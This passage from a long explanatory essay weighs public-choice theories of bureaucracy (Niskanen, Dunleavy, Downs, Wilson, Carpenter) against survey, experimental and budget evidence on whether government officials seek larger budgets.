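Ministers decided the outcome in both cases, and made the merged service a government department against the advice of both sets of officials. In 2001 a new government recombined the service with the small policy ministry, apparently without consulting officials. One department's enthusiasm shows that bureau-shaping does happen, but the other's resistance is hard to reconcile with a model in which all senior officials want the same thing.

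Dollery and Hamburger looked for the pattern across Australia's whole federal government, comparing the 142 agencies in its 1982–83 budget with the 163 that existed in 1991–92. Only 15 of the 67 new agencies came from separating policy work from service delivery. Staff numbers in regulatory and taxing agencies rose by 52 percent, as one might expect if officials seek bigger budgets where the core share is large. But across all agencies, those with a larger core share did not grow faster.

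The Australian figures don't fit Niskanen's model either. Total employment, including staff the government moved to its own corporations, barely changed in a decade when the economy grew by about 30 percent. Jobs in social services increased by about a third while defence shrank, roughly as one would expect under the Labor governments of the time. Dollery and Hamburger concluded that both models exaggerate officials' power, though they did not adjust for changes in technology or population.

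### Can the model absorb any result?

Supporters of the model could explain much of this evidence by redefining their terms. Permanent secretaries now do more management, but supervising the policy process is prestigious and brings them close to ministers, so it might count as the kind of work they want. Marsh and colleagues anticipated this reply and thought it exposed a deeper fault, citing the economist Amartya Sen's warning that a loose enough definition of self-interest will fit whatever a person does.

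James's revised account can be tested, because it predicts that agencies will last as long as politicians care about how services are managed. If that concern fades, officials may reshape their departments in the opposite direction. The agencies did decline after a peak at which Next Steps involved nearly eight in ten civil servants. Talbot and Talbot's *One step forward, two steps back* puts the later figure at fewer than one in four. Elston (2014), in *Reinterpreting agencies in UK central government*, found that staff in the remaining agencies were helping to make policy and that departments had drawn the agencies closer.

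In his foreword to Policy Exchange's *Smaller Better Higher Paid* (2025), the former Treasury official John Kingman reports that the number of civil servants working on policy doubled between 2015 and 2024. This growth fits Dunleavy's view that senior officials prefer policy work, but Kingman blames mismanagement, and leaving the European Union also created a great deal of policy work.

The decline of the agencies supports James only if ministers lost interest in management before the decline began. To show that, a researcher would need a measure of ministers' interest that did not depend on what happened to the agencies. Otherwise a supporter of the model could count both the creation of the agencies and their decline in its favour.

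## The view that mission, autonomy and reputation drive agencies

The New Zealand officials who fought to keep their employment service said that policy advice would suffer without it. Niskanen would have expected them to resist, but not for that reason. Several writers have based their accounts on officials like these, who care about what their agency does or how freely it can do it. Such officials see a budget as a means to those ends, and sometimes as a hindrance.

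### Five kinds of official

In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) assumed that officials serve their own interests "at least part of the time". They want power, income, prestige, security and convenience, but they may also be loyal to an idea or an institution, take pride in good work and wish to serve the public. He divided officials into five types according to which of these goals dominate. His definitions imply different attitudes to budgets, although none of them mentions budgets.

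| Type | What they seek | What they would probably want from a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | More power, income and prestige | Growth, if it brings promotion; a better job elsewhere would do as well |
| Conserver | Security and convenience | No cuts, and no growth that brings upheaval |
| Zealot | The success of one narrow policy | More for that policy, even at the expense of colleagues |
| Advocate | The good of a whole organisation | More for the organisation, shared out on merit |
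| Statesman | The good of society | Whatever the work is worth compared with other uses of the money |

Downs's example of a zealot was Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for American military aircraft. Niskanen later used "zealot" for anyone devoted to their bureau's work. Downs would have called most of these people advocates.

If Downs is right, how hard an agency pushes for money depends on who works there, which changes over time. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations*, describes how a fast-growing organisation attracts climbers, who give way to conservers when growth slows. Growth may therefore produce budget-seekers as well as result from their efforts, so finding ambitious officials in expanding agencies wouldn't show that ambition had caused the expansion.

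Downs also differed from Niskanen in thinking that democracies provide fewer public services than well-informed voters would want. In a 1960 article he had concluded that government budgets were also too small. He was more cautious about budgets in the 1964 paper, because agencies watched by well-informed voters would get more done with the same money.

The scheme is weak because it can explain almost any budget request after the fact. An official who asks for more money could be a climber, a zealot or an advocate, and one who doesn't could be a conserver or a statesman.

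### Wilson on autonomy

Downs expected every bureau to defend and expand a "territory" of policy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson agreed that bureaus defend their territory but was less sure that they try to expand it. In *The Investigators*, his 1978 book on the FBI and federal narcotics agents, he wrote that public executives are moved mainly by "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets" (quoted in The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co*). Wilson called an agency autonomous to the degree that it can act independently of the groups with authority to constrain it.

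Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) applied this idea to all of American government. The officials he describes care about budgets, but they also answer to the President, congressional committees and the courts, whose demands often conflict, as Law & Liberty's *When They're Too Good at Their Job* explains. A new task can bring a rival agency that claims the same work, interest groups that fight over it, or failures that attract investigators. Each of these gives outsiders a reason to interfere, so an agency head may prefer to forgo the task and its money.

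A policy consultant who blogs as davekasten describes one of Wilson's cases, in which the FBI did not want money to pursue drug traffickers because agents could solve a kidnapping but could never "solve" the drug trade. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, also wanted to keep his agents away from temptation, which is common in drug cases, according to the Kirkus review of *The Investigators*. The FBI later tried joint task forces with the Drug Enforcement Administration, but judged them ineffective in an internal evaluation. In 1979 the heads of the two agencies agreed that informal cooperation worked better. The FBI got authority over drug offences only in January 1982, when the Attorney General announced it, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1982).

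Wilson's second case is the Department of Agriculture, which tried to give away the food stamp programme although it made up two-thirds of the department's budget. A White House memo by Cannon (1975), in *Food Stamps*, put its cost at $200 million in 1968 and an estimated $6.6 billion in 1976. At a press briefing on food stamps (transcript in the Ford Library), the Agriculture Secretary, Earl Butz, joked that the Interior Department was always trying to take over half of his department, "but the wrong half".

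In a third case, the armed services accepted lower budgets in exchange for less supervision by the Pentagon.

These cases count against Niskanen's original model, but two of them fit other theories just as well. Nearly all food stamp money goes to the people who receive the stamps, so Dunleavy would also expect senior officials to be glad to lose it. A smaller budget with less supervision may contain more spare money, which officials want under Niskanen's revised theory. The FBI's reluctance is stronger evidence, since money for drug investigations would have paid for more FBI agents. Even so, a budget-maximiser who planned ahead might have refused that money. Hoover ran the bureau for 48 years, and a corruption scandal could have reduced its later budgets by more than the drug money would have added.

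Wilson also chose his cases to illustrate an argument, and there are cases on the other side. In 2002 Agriculture Secretary Ann Veneman helped defeat a plan to move her department's whole animal and plant inspection service to the new Department of Homeland Security, and the department lost only its border inspectors. Her former chief of staff told the story in Agri-Pulse's *History suggests moving USDA food programs unlikely*. An agency head who guards her autonomy might well resist such a transfer, but so would one who wants a large budget.

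### Carpenter on reputation

Wilson thought that an agency wins autonomy by building enough goodwill and prestige that its critics stand to lose by attacking it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, centred his work on this process.

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) opens with Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot persuaded the House of Representatives to move the nation's forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own, so that he could charge for their use and restrict grazing. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country, opposed him and lost. The transfer enlarged Pinchot's agency. Officials who value autonomy don't object to growth in itself, and they may fight hard for a task that suits their expertise and pleases their allies.

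Carpenter's later work is about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a prescription drug before anyone can sell it in the United States. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007) points out that the FDA has fewer resources than most government agencies, yet its veto influences medical research and drug companies worldwide. He attributes much of that power to its reputation as a protector of patients and a careful judge of science. Companies and doctors also know it as an enforcer.

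An agency has to maintain its reputation with several audiences at once. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, the public admired the FDA, Congress respected it, drug companies feared it and scientists broadly accepted it. What pleases one audience may offend another. The historian Beverly Gage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Public choice theories of the FBI* (2016), describes this problem at the FBI, where Hoover's close relations with congressmen and presidents kept threatening the bureau's reputation for being above party politics.

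If officials protect their reputations, they should seek tasks that confirm their audiences' existing image of them and neglect tasks that could damage it. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the FDA sometimes emphasises safety less and helps drug development along, citing its regulation of drugs already on sale. A budget-maximiser would have no obvious reason to treat drugs differently before and after approval, but an official protecting a reputation would, because withdrawing a drug suggests that approving it was a mistake.

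### Why a drug regulator might wait too long

A regulator can make two mistakes with a new drug. If it approves one that turns out to be dangerous, the victims can be identified and their families know what happened. If it delays a good drug, some patients die who would have lived had they received it, but nobody can tell which ones.

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year if it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden defect, which would kill 3,000 people on balance in the first year. Another year of trials would reveal any defect. Approving the drug now saves an expected 900 lives and costs an expected 300, so waiting costs the public 600 lives. But a regulator who gets the blame for every death from a bad drug, and for only a tenth of the deaths from delay, weighs 300 against 90 and waits. In general, such a regulator waits if

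qH > k(1 − q)B

where q is the chance of a defect, H is the harm it would do, B is the benefit of a year's earlier approval, and k is the share of deaths from delay for which the regulator gets the blame. The public's interest corresponds to k = 1. In this example the regulator approves the drug only if k is above one third.

The formula predicts faster reviews when patients organise and speak to reporters, because this raises k. AIDS activists did so in October 1988, when they besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. A drug for a disease whose sufferers are scattered, or don't know that a treatment exists, should take longer to review even if the medical case is equally good.

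But caution is sometimes right. If the defect in the example would kill 12,000 people, waiting would be better for the public too. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her delay greatly strengthened the FDA's reputation as a protector, and is hard to call excessive.

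Critics think the habit spread beyond such cases. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators gain their colleagues' esteem by turning away anything that might do harm, and that the FDA has delayed or rejected vaccines, painkillers and artificial joints as a result. The review supports this claim about motives with examples, but doesn't measure how many people have died because of delay. Measuring that would be difficult because companies also abandon promising compounds halfway through testing when they expect the FDA to refuse them. Carpenter notes that the press rarely reports these decisions.

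Some evidence points the other way. A drug that slightly raises the rate of a common illness may hurt many people before anyone traces the harm to it. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale in the United States from 1999 until 2004, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A study of 884 drug applications to the FDA from 1990 to 2004, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status*, found that companies with higher scientific standing got faster reviews. Reviewers worried about their reputations might feel safer approving a respected company's drug, but that company's applications may be better, and the regulator may also favour firms it knows. The study can't show whether reviews are too slow on average.

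The evidence that blame influences the FDA's decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the FDA is too cautious overall. In other agencies, the same asymmetry can encourage action instead of delay. *Law & Liberty* describes how an intelligence agency suffers badly if it fails to prevent a terrorist attack, while other people bear the loss of privacy from its surveillance. Its officials are safer doing more, so they will err towards collecting too much information.

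### Committed staff and what they cost

Scholars of public administration call a disposition to serve the public or a mission "public service motivation". Their theory is that people with more of it are more likely to take public jobs and to work hard without close supervision. Downs similarly expected bureaus to hire people who already shared the bureau's aims, because changing people's deepest aims is expensive and risky.

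A government that hires committed people may later want something they oppose. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, asks the reader to imagine a senior official who has spent her career enforcing pollution laws and must then serve a president who cares more about deregulating industry. An official who wanted only a larger budget would adapt to whatever the new president would fund.

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why a legislature would staff its agencies with people with strong views of their own. In their model, some officials ("zealots") care about policy and the rest ("slackers") care only about pay. Each official decides whether to study the subject in depth and, after the first of two periods, whether to stay. Outside jobs pay more. The expertise is useful mainly inside the agency, so an official who studies and then loses her job has wasted much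 of the effort.

The legislature decides how much discretion to give officials. Suppose it wants a policy outcome of 0, while zealots want 2. The outcome is the setting an official chooses plus the effect of circumstances, which is equally likely to be any number from −10 to 10. Only an official who has studied the subject can see the circumstances in time to adjust the setting for them.

If nobody studies the problem, the legislature does best to fix the setting at 0, and the outcome misses the legislature's target by 5 on average. An expert zealot with complete freedom would always produce an outcome of 2. The legislature can do slightly better by limiting her to settings between −8 and 8, which leaves the outcome at 2 in four cases out of five and reduces the average miss to 1.8. The resulting policy is much better than the legislature could make alone, but it is usually the one the official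 prefers.

The zealot has to find the study worthwhile. With this much discretion, expertise cuts her average distance from her own target from 5 to 0.4, a gain of 4.6 per period. Say that studying costs her 5.5 and that staying for the second period costs her 1 in lost pay. She would not study for one period's work. She also knows that if she left, her replacement might be another zealot, who would study and produce the policy she wants anyway. Her expected gain from studying is

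4.6 + t[4.6(1 − z) − 1]

where t is the chance that she can keep her job if she wants it and z is the chance that a replacement would be a zealot.

| Chance of keeping the job | Chance that a replacement is a zealot | Gain from studying | Worth the cost of 5.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5.8 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3 | No |
| 90% | 75% | 4.7 | No |

Job security matters because it gives her time to use what she has learned. More surprisingly, an agency with more committed recruits may end up with fewer experts (last row), because when zealots are common, each can leave the hard work to the others.

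Slackers never study, because better policy is worth nothing to them, and they leave for higher pay. The experienced experts who remain are therefore all zealots. Reformers once hoped that a secure civil service would supply "neutral competence", meaning experts with no policy aims of their own. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the only competence a legislature can get is politicised. The bargain fails if jobs are insecure, pay is too far below what officials could earn elsewhere, the subject is too hard to learn, or officials' aims are too far from the legislature's. In the last case the legislature allows no discretion and employs clerks rather than experts.

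This result depends on discretion being the only reward the legislature can offer. In the model, it can't pay a bonus for expertise or punish an official for a bad outcome. If the government paid more than outside employers, slackers would stay too. Slackers might also study if their knowledge would earn them a better job in industry. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that an agency whose expertise has little value in the private sector needs quite different pay and promotion rules from one whose expertise is valuable there.

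Gailmard and Patty did not test their model on data, but they cite research that fits it. Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman found that career officials in Washington were at their most conservative late in the Reagan administration. Gailmard and Patty, writing in 2007, add that even those officials were much more liberal than the Congress of their own day. In the model, a sensible legislature accepts a similar gap in exchange for expertise, so the gap need not mean that politicians have lost control of their officials.

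### Where the predictions coincide

Niskanen's point that public-spirited officials also want larger budgets applies to all these accounts. Pinchot needed money for foresters to run the national forests. A drug regulator that wants to be both fast and careful needs money for more reviewers, whether it comes from Congress or from fees on applicants. A budget request is therefore almost no help in deciding which theory is right.

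The theories disagree when money comes with something that officials dislike, or when something they value changes and the money does not.

| What happens | If heads and staff want the largest budget | If they put mission, autonomy or reputation first |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor offers money and posts for a task that doesn't suit the agency | They accept | They refuse, or try to pass the task on |
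| A sponsor offers more money with closer supervision | They accept | They may prefer less money and more freedom |
| The press starts to report deaths from delay, but the budget stays the same | They decide at the same speed | They decide faster |
| A president takes away officials' discretion but leaves pay and budget alone | Few leave | Committed experts leave |

The first test also separates Wilson's view from the theory of public service motivation. An official devoted to reducing crime would take on drug trafficking if she thought her agency could do some good, even at the risk of failure and scandal, while an official who cared mainly about autonomy would not.

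These tests are hard to run on real agencies. Sponsors seldom offer money and supervision separately, and an agency head who expects to refuse a task may discourage the offer before anyone records it. Experimenters can set the terms of an offer, but their subjects may not be officials and the budgets may not be real. The fourth test is probably the most practical, because governments keep records of who resigns and when. Researchers would still need to compare experts who lost discretion with similar experts who kept it, because a president who restricts an agency's decisions often cuts its budget too.

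## Do officials want larger budgets, and do they gain from them?

Since the 1960s, researchers have been asking American officials whether they want larger budgets. The answers vary far more than Niskanen's first model allows, and they depend on whether the question is about government in general or the official's own agency.

### Federal executives compared with the public

In *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat*, Julie Dolan (2002) used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare how much the public wanted to spend with how much the Senior Executive Service, the US federal government's top career managers, wanted to spend. Dolan found that the executives preferred less spending than the public in most areas, including those their own departments handled. According to Government Executive, a magazine for federal managers, the executives wanted more spending than the public did on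 only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. The magazine also reported that 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, the federal pension programme, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

Executives at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all part of their department's work. They thought public schools, which were outside its remit, deserved an increase more. Dolan argued that self-serving officials would have favoured their own programmes much more clearly. Her finding also weakens Niskanen's point that public-spirited officials want large budgets too, since these executives apparently did not put their department's work ahead of other uses of the money.

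Dolan acknowledged that the executives may have known more about what the government already spent. Experiments on voters suggest that such knowledge matters. Mohr and Kearney (2021) review several of them in *Behavioral-Experimental Public Budgeting and Financial Management*. In 1982 Arrington and Jordan told some voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, what each city service cost per person and told others nothing, and the two groups had different priorities. Simonsen and Robbins found in Eugene, Oregon, that people who learned the cost of a service supported it less. In a later experiment in Connecticut, voters accepted tax increases for cheap services but were put off by the price of expensive ones.

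Social Security is the most expensive federal programme, so knowledge of costs should make executives' views on spending differ most from the public's there. This explanation also fits foreign aid, because Americans tend to greatly overestimate its share of the budget, and someone who knows the true figure has less reason to want a cut. Knowledge of costs doesn't obviously explain why the executives wanted more spending on the environment.

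In a University of Turin experiment that Walker describes, participants could change a city's spending and also the taxes, fees and debt that paid for it. Almost half chose to raise both spending and revenue, but on average participants wanted a total budget only 2.4 percent above the actual one. Dolan's executives were more frugal than the public, but perhaps only because the public had not been shown how the spending would be paid for. The comparison would be fairer if both groups knew what each programme cost before answering.

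The Social Security gap may also have arisen because many of the executives had little personal stake in the programme. Most federal employees hired before 1984 belonged to a separate pension scheme and earned no Social Security from their government work.

Dolan also asked about spending on programmes, not on officials' own offices. Nearly all Social Security money, for example, goes to pensioners. On Dunleavy's account, even a selfish official would be indifferent to most of the spending in her survey and would care about the core budget, which pays for colleagues and equipment. An executive could want less for AIDS research and still want two more deputies. Finally, the executives could sound frugal in an interview without giving anything up. The study is good evidence that senior officials do not favour big government in general, but much weaker evidence about what they want for their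 own agencies.

### Heads of state agencies

Since 1964 the American State Administrators Project, directed from the University of North Carolina, has sent questionnaires to the heads of agencies in all fifty states. Unlike Dolan, it asks both whether the state's programmes and spending should expand and whether those of the head's own agency should. Wright and Hebert reported the results up to 1978, when about 1,400 of 3,300 heads replied.

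| What state agency heads wanted | 1964 | 1974 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion of state programmes and spending overall | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| No expansion of their own agency's | 25% | 15% | 21% |
| Expansion of their own agency's by 15 percent or more | 31% | Nearly 50% | Just under a third |

In 1964 another 41 percent wanted their agency to expand by less than 15 percent. Most agency heads therefore wanted growth, but most did not choose the largest increase on the form, which a budget maximiser presumably would have chosen.

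Wright and Hebert attribute the jump in the first row to Proposition 13, the property tax cut that California voters passed in June 1978. But part of the jump may come from a change in the questionnaire. Earlier versions let agency heads choose among several sizes of increase for the state as a whole, and the 1978 version did not. The share of heads who opposed growth in their own agency rose only from 15 to 21 percent.

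Inflation makes the third row harder to interpret. American consumer prices rose by about 1 percent in 1964 and about 11 percent in 1974. An agency head who asked for 15 percent more in 1964 wanted her agency to do much more, but one who asked for the same increase in 1974 may have wanted it to do only a little more. The apparent rise in ambition between those years could be mostly due to inflation.

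The gap between the first two rows is harder to dismiss. In 1978 more than 75 percent of heads wanted their own agency to expand and 53 percent opposed expansion overall, so at least 28 percent must have held both views. Any one of them may have sincerely believed that other agencies had too much. But if heads judged all agencies impartially, opposition to growth should be roughly as common for their own agency as for the state as a whole, and it was less than half as common. Dolan's health officials showed no such favouritism, perhaps because they weren't asked about their own offices.

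Heads' views on spending also differed by type of agency. Nearly 80 percent of the heads of staff agencies, which serve the rest of the government, wanted restraint in state spending. The heads of criminal justice and human services agencies were among the most in favour of expansion. This fits the idea that people join agencies whose work they believe in, but a head who deals every day with prisoners or poor families may also see needs that a personnel director does not.

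The survey also bears on Wilson's claim that officials value autonomy more than money. In 1978 a majority of state agency heads wanted more federal aid, even though they believed that it led to national interference in state affairs and that Washington was too involved in their policies, staffing and administration. If Wilson is right, these concerns should have made them hesitate to want more aid. However, nearly half of the heads also believed that their governor and legislature supervised federally funded work less closely than state-funded work. An agency that took federal money accepted more federal control in exchange for less state control, and may have gained autonomy overall.

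Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used eight surveys in the series, the last from 1998, to place agency heads on a scale from those who wanted no growth to those who wanted a great deal. They related the groups to Downs's types of official. A substantial proportion of heads wanted no expansion of their own agency or of the state's budget, and the proportions shifted from survey to survey.

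Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, extended the data to 2008 and analysed the views of about 9,500 administrators. They examined what distinguishes "budget minimizers", who want neither their agency nor the state budget to grow. The administrators' characteristics and attitudes mattered, as did the governor, the agency's client groups, and the state's budget rules and finances.

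That result complicates every survey of this kind. If a tight-fisted governor makes agency heads less likely to say they want growth, their answers may partly reflect what they think they can get. A head who would gladly double her agency may tell a researcher she wants nothing extra because she has stopped considering it. The surveys would then understate how much officials would want if the money were available, which is what Niskanen's model is about.

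Budget requests are a less direct measure of what agency heads want because, as Arapis and Bowling note, heads may ask for more or less than they want for strategic reasons. Ryu, Bowling, Cho and colleagues (2007) studied how state agencies' requests related to political principals' priorities and interest groups' influence, as well as to administrators' aspirations. When Wright and Hebert asked agency heads in 1978 who had initiated changes in their agency's priorities, 69 percent named its staff, 55 percent named legislators and 40 percent named the governor. Some requests for more money must therefore begin with the sponsor.

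### Do public-spirited officials want more?

Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, found that state agency heads who acted from a broad sense of the public interest, or who valued accountability and transparency, tended to want less budget growth. Niskanen had expected public-spirited officials to seek larger budgets. Such heads resemble Downs's statesman, who compares an agency's work with other uses of the money. But a head who wants to appear public-spirited may also want to appear thrifty, and that alone could produce the pattern.

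Donald Moynihan tested the same link in a 2013 experiment, summarised in Chung, Rhee and Liu's *A Systematic Review of Experimental Approaches on Public Service Motivation*. He gave 140 American students a short scenario listing previous years' budgets for various programmes, including welfare support and social services, and asked them to allocate funds. The students then answered a questionnaire about their motivation to serve the public. Those who reported stronger motivation did not set significantly higher budgets.

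Taken at face value, this result contradicts both Niskanen, who would expect motivated people to spend more, and Burke, whose results suggest they would spend less. But with 140 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, since a simple correlation weaker than about 0.17 would not be statistically significant. Unlike officials, the students also had no staff, clients or agency to defend.

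The order of the tasks is another problem, because people who have just divided up a welfare budget may describe their own motives differently. In an experiment with 4,763 public employees in Chile, answers to questions about ethical behaviour changed depending on whether the questions about public service motivation came before or after them.

Chung and colleagues found 26 experiments on public service motivation published by mid-2020. Moynihan's was the only one that looked at budget maximisation. Eleven of the 26 used only students, and almost all measured motivation by asking people about it. People's reported motives may also poorly predict decisions that require them to give something up. In a German experiment by Markus Tepe, students who reported more public service motivation were more trusting in a game played for small sums but were no more likely to have chosen a degree in public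 administration.

### A budget game in Pittsburgh

Walker wanted to observe officials' preferences without asking about them directly. In August 1994 he set up a computer at the Port Authority of Allegheny County, which runs Pittsburgh's buses and light rail, and collected usable answers from 43 managers. They responded to 41 statements about their work and their agency. Then they redistributed its budget among six divisions, first with the total unchanged, then with 20 percent more money, and then with 20 percent less.

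Walker had worked out how an official would answer each statement under the theories of Niskanen, Dunleavy and the sociologist Marshall Meyer. In Meyer's theory, officials respond to uncertainty by adding rules, auditors and layers of administration. Under Walker's statistical test, a manager counted as consistent with a theory if at least 29 of their 41 answers matched it.

| Theory | Average number of matching answers | Managers consistent with the theory |
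|---|---|---|
| Niskanen | 23.1 | 2 of 43 |
| Meyer | 27.1 | 13 of 43 |
| Dunleavy | 31.7 | 36 of 43 |

These lopsided figures depend on how Walker matched answers to theories. He counted agreement that the agency should "broaden the scope of its responsibilities" in public transport as support for Dunleavy, although many readers would take it as a sign of empire-building. He counted agreement that public servants face too many rules as support for Niskanen, although an official who wanted autonomy and didn't care about money would also agree. Dunleavy's theory also had more ways to be counted as correct, because the answer it predicted could depend on the manager's rank.

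The budget exercise is better evidence because it required less interpretation. Many managers moved money away from their own divisions, when under Niskanen's theory they should have moved it towards them. They tended to favour planning and marketing, and to cut finance unless they worked there. This fits Dolan's finding that officials don't automatically put their own programmes first, and these managers were dividing up the budget of an agency they knew well.

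However, the managers knew that their choices on the computer would not affect any real budget, so a manager who gave up a tenth of her division's money in a game might still fight for it in a meeting. Only three of the 43 were senior managers, the group Niskanen and Dunleavy disagree about most.

Later experiments have rarely used real officials. Mohr and Kearney list 17 papers on experiments in public budgeting and finance. Most used voters, students or online panels, and only two recruited public managers or civil servants. One was about following rules and the other about choosing contractors.

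### Salaries and promotion

Salary comes first on Niskanen's list of things that rise with a bureau's budget, and it is the easiest of the listed rewards to measure. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected appraisals of the model and evidence on it two decades after Niskanen's book appeared.

Public pay rules help explain the weak link between salaries and budgets that Niskanen conceded in the 1990s. Tepe and Vanhuysse (2017), in *Are future bureaucrats more prosocial?*, observe that officials have little influence over their salaries, for instance because they are on fixed career tracks. Their remaining incentives are mostly non-monetary, such as more subordinates, a bigger budget or a larger office. An official who enjoys running a large organisation therefore has a reason to want growth even if her pay never changes.

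Growth could still help officials' careers by creating senior posts, but a comparison of average salaries might not show this. Suppose an agency has 100 staff who earn $80,000 on average. It grows, promotes ten of them with raises of $10,000, and hires 20 juniors at $50,000. The average salary falls to about $75,800, although ten people are better off and nobody is worse off. To find out whether officials gain from growth, a researcher has to follow individuals and compare them with similar people in agencies that did not grow. Even then, a talented manager might win both a promotion and a bigger budget without either causing the other.

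In Walker's survey, 22 of the 43 managers expected at least one promotion within five years, and 30 expected the agency to have more employees by then. It would help to know whether the same managers expected both. Walker instead took the answers as a sign that the managers saw their careers as mobile, which he thought supported Dunleavy.

Resignations might reveal more than salaries about whether staff gain from an agency's growth, because they reflect everything that makes a job worth keeping, not just pay. Quit rates varied widely among federal agencies in the 1960s and 1970s. If staff benefit from growth in any way, they should quit growing agencies less often than similar agencies that aren't growing.

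Niskanen proposed lowering senior officials' pay as their budgets rise. If pay hardly depends on budgets now, this would create a new incentive rather than correct an existing one. The new incentive would have to outweigh the satisfaction of running a large bureau and, for some officials, the wish to do more for the public.

### Officials as voters

Officials could also pursue larger budgets by voting, as Moe argued. The effect would be small in a general election and larger where few other people vote. Suppose public employees are 15 percent of the adults in a state, and 60 percent of them favour a spending measure on which other adults are evenly split. If 75 percent of public employees and 60 percent of other adults vote, the measure wins 51.8 percent of the vote. In a school board election with turnouts of 30 and 10 percent respectively, the same preferences would produce 53.5 percent.

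The calculation assumes that public employees want more spending than other people do, but surveys of senior officials give little support for that. State agency heads were nearly evenly divided about expanding state programmes in 1978, and the executives in Dolan's study wanted less spending than the public did. But the research that Gailmard and Patty cite found that career officials in Washington were more liberal than Congress. None of these studies covers the teachers, police officers and clerks who cast most of the public sector's votes. These employees may care more than their superiors do about a budget that protects their jobs. A direct test would compare how public and private employees with similar incomes and politics vote on the same tax measure.

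### Wanting more and wanting the most

On this evidence, Niskanen was right that officials usually want more money for their own agencies. At least seven in ten state agency heads did in 1964, 1974 and 1978, even when most of them opposed growth elsewhere. But many wanted only a moderate increase and some wanted none, so he was wrong to treat them all as wanting as much as they could get.

That difference matters a great deal in his model because the loss to the public grows with the square of the excess output. In the main example, a head who gets the largest possible budget causes a loss of $2,778, after counting what suppliers gain. A head content with 15 percent more than the efficient budget would spend $11,500 on about 112 units instead of the efficient 100, and the loss would be $86.

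But a head who wants 15 percent more may want the same again next year. With demand unchanged, five such increases would take her budget past the maximiser's $19,444, though each request was moderate. The state surveys give some reason to worry about this. State revenues grew more than fivefold between 1963 and 1977, yet about the same share of heads wanted an increase of 15 percent or more in 1978 as in 1964. Prices and public demand had also risen, though, and many of the heads must have been different people. Surveying the same heads before and after a large increase would show whether more money satisfies them.

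## Do agencies produce and spend more than their sponsors want?

An agency head's desire for a larger budget costs the public money only if she gets it. Niskanen gave two answers to how agencies' budgets and output compare with what their sponsors would choose. His original model predicts excess output, and his revised theory predicts waste. Most studies can detect only one of these.

Niskanen noted in 1975 that nobody had yet tested the claim about excess output directly, but he did examine how appropriations changed when governments merged bureaus. Conybeare reports that some merged bureaus got larger budgets than Niskanen estimated they would have got separately, which Niskanen took as a sign that size gives a bureau power over its sponsor. But a government may merge two agencies because it plans to do more in their field, in which case the budget would rise even if the sponsor were fully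 in charge.

### Do budgets shrink when costs fall?

In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire found a way to test for excess output without measuring what the output was worth. Economists had already estimated how the quantity of various public services responds to price. Demand is elastic if a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity by more than 1 percent, so that total spending rises, and inelastic if the quantity rises by less than 1 percent, so that spending falls.

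In Niskanen's original model, a fall in costs never shrinks the bureau's budget. It may do so if the sponsor pays by the unit and chooses the quantity. The table uses the demand line from Niskanen's main example (a = 200, b = 1) and assumes that every unit costs the same.

| Cost per unit | Units if the sponsor chooses | Sponsor's spending | Units under an all-or-nothing offer | Bureau's budget |
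|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 80 | $9,600 | 160 | $19,200 |
| $100 | 100 | $10,000 | 200 | $20,000 |
| $60 | 140 | $8,400 | 200 | $20,000 |
| $50 | 150 | $7,500 | 200 | $20,000 |

Once the cost is below $100, a sponsor that chooses for itself spends less as the service gets cheaper. The bureau's budget never falls. In general, the elasticity along the line that links a bureau's budget per unit to its output is

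2a/(bQ) − 1

A bureau in Niskanen's model never produces more than a/b units, so this figure is always at least 1. For the bureau in his main example, which produces 166.7 units, it is 1.4.

Most of the elasticity estimates available at the time were below 1. McGuire found three studies that reported 19 elasticities in total, only six of them above 1. Conybeare lists a few exceptions, including state spending on hospitals and local spending on municipal courts. Taken literally, an elasticity below 1 means that the bureau could get a bigger budget by producing less, which a budget maximiser would do. A simpler explanation is that the sponsors were choosing how much to buy.

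In Niskanen's defence, McGuire himself suggested that most of the estimates came from local governments, where sponsors may know more and take a larger part in budget decisions than sponsors of federal bureaus do. If this explains the results, they are evidence against applying the model to local governments, but not to federal bureaus such as the Pentagon.

The test is also demanding because it checks whether a bureau captures the whole value of its service. Suppose an agency always persuades its sponsor to take a tenth more than the sponsor wants. When the cost falls from $60 to $50 a unit, the agency's output rises from 154 to 165 units and its budget falls from $9,240 to $8,250. Demand looks inelastic because the budget falls with the cost, even though the agency overproduces every year.

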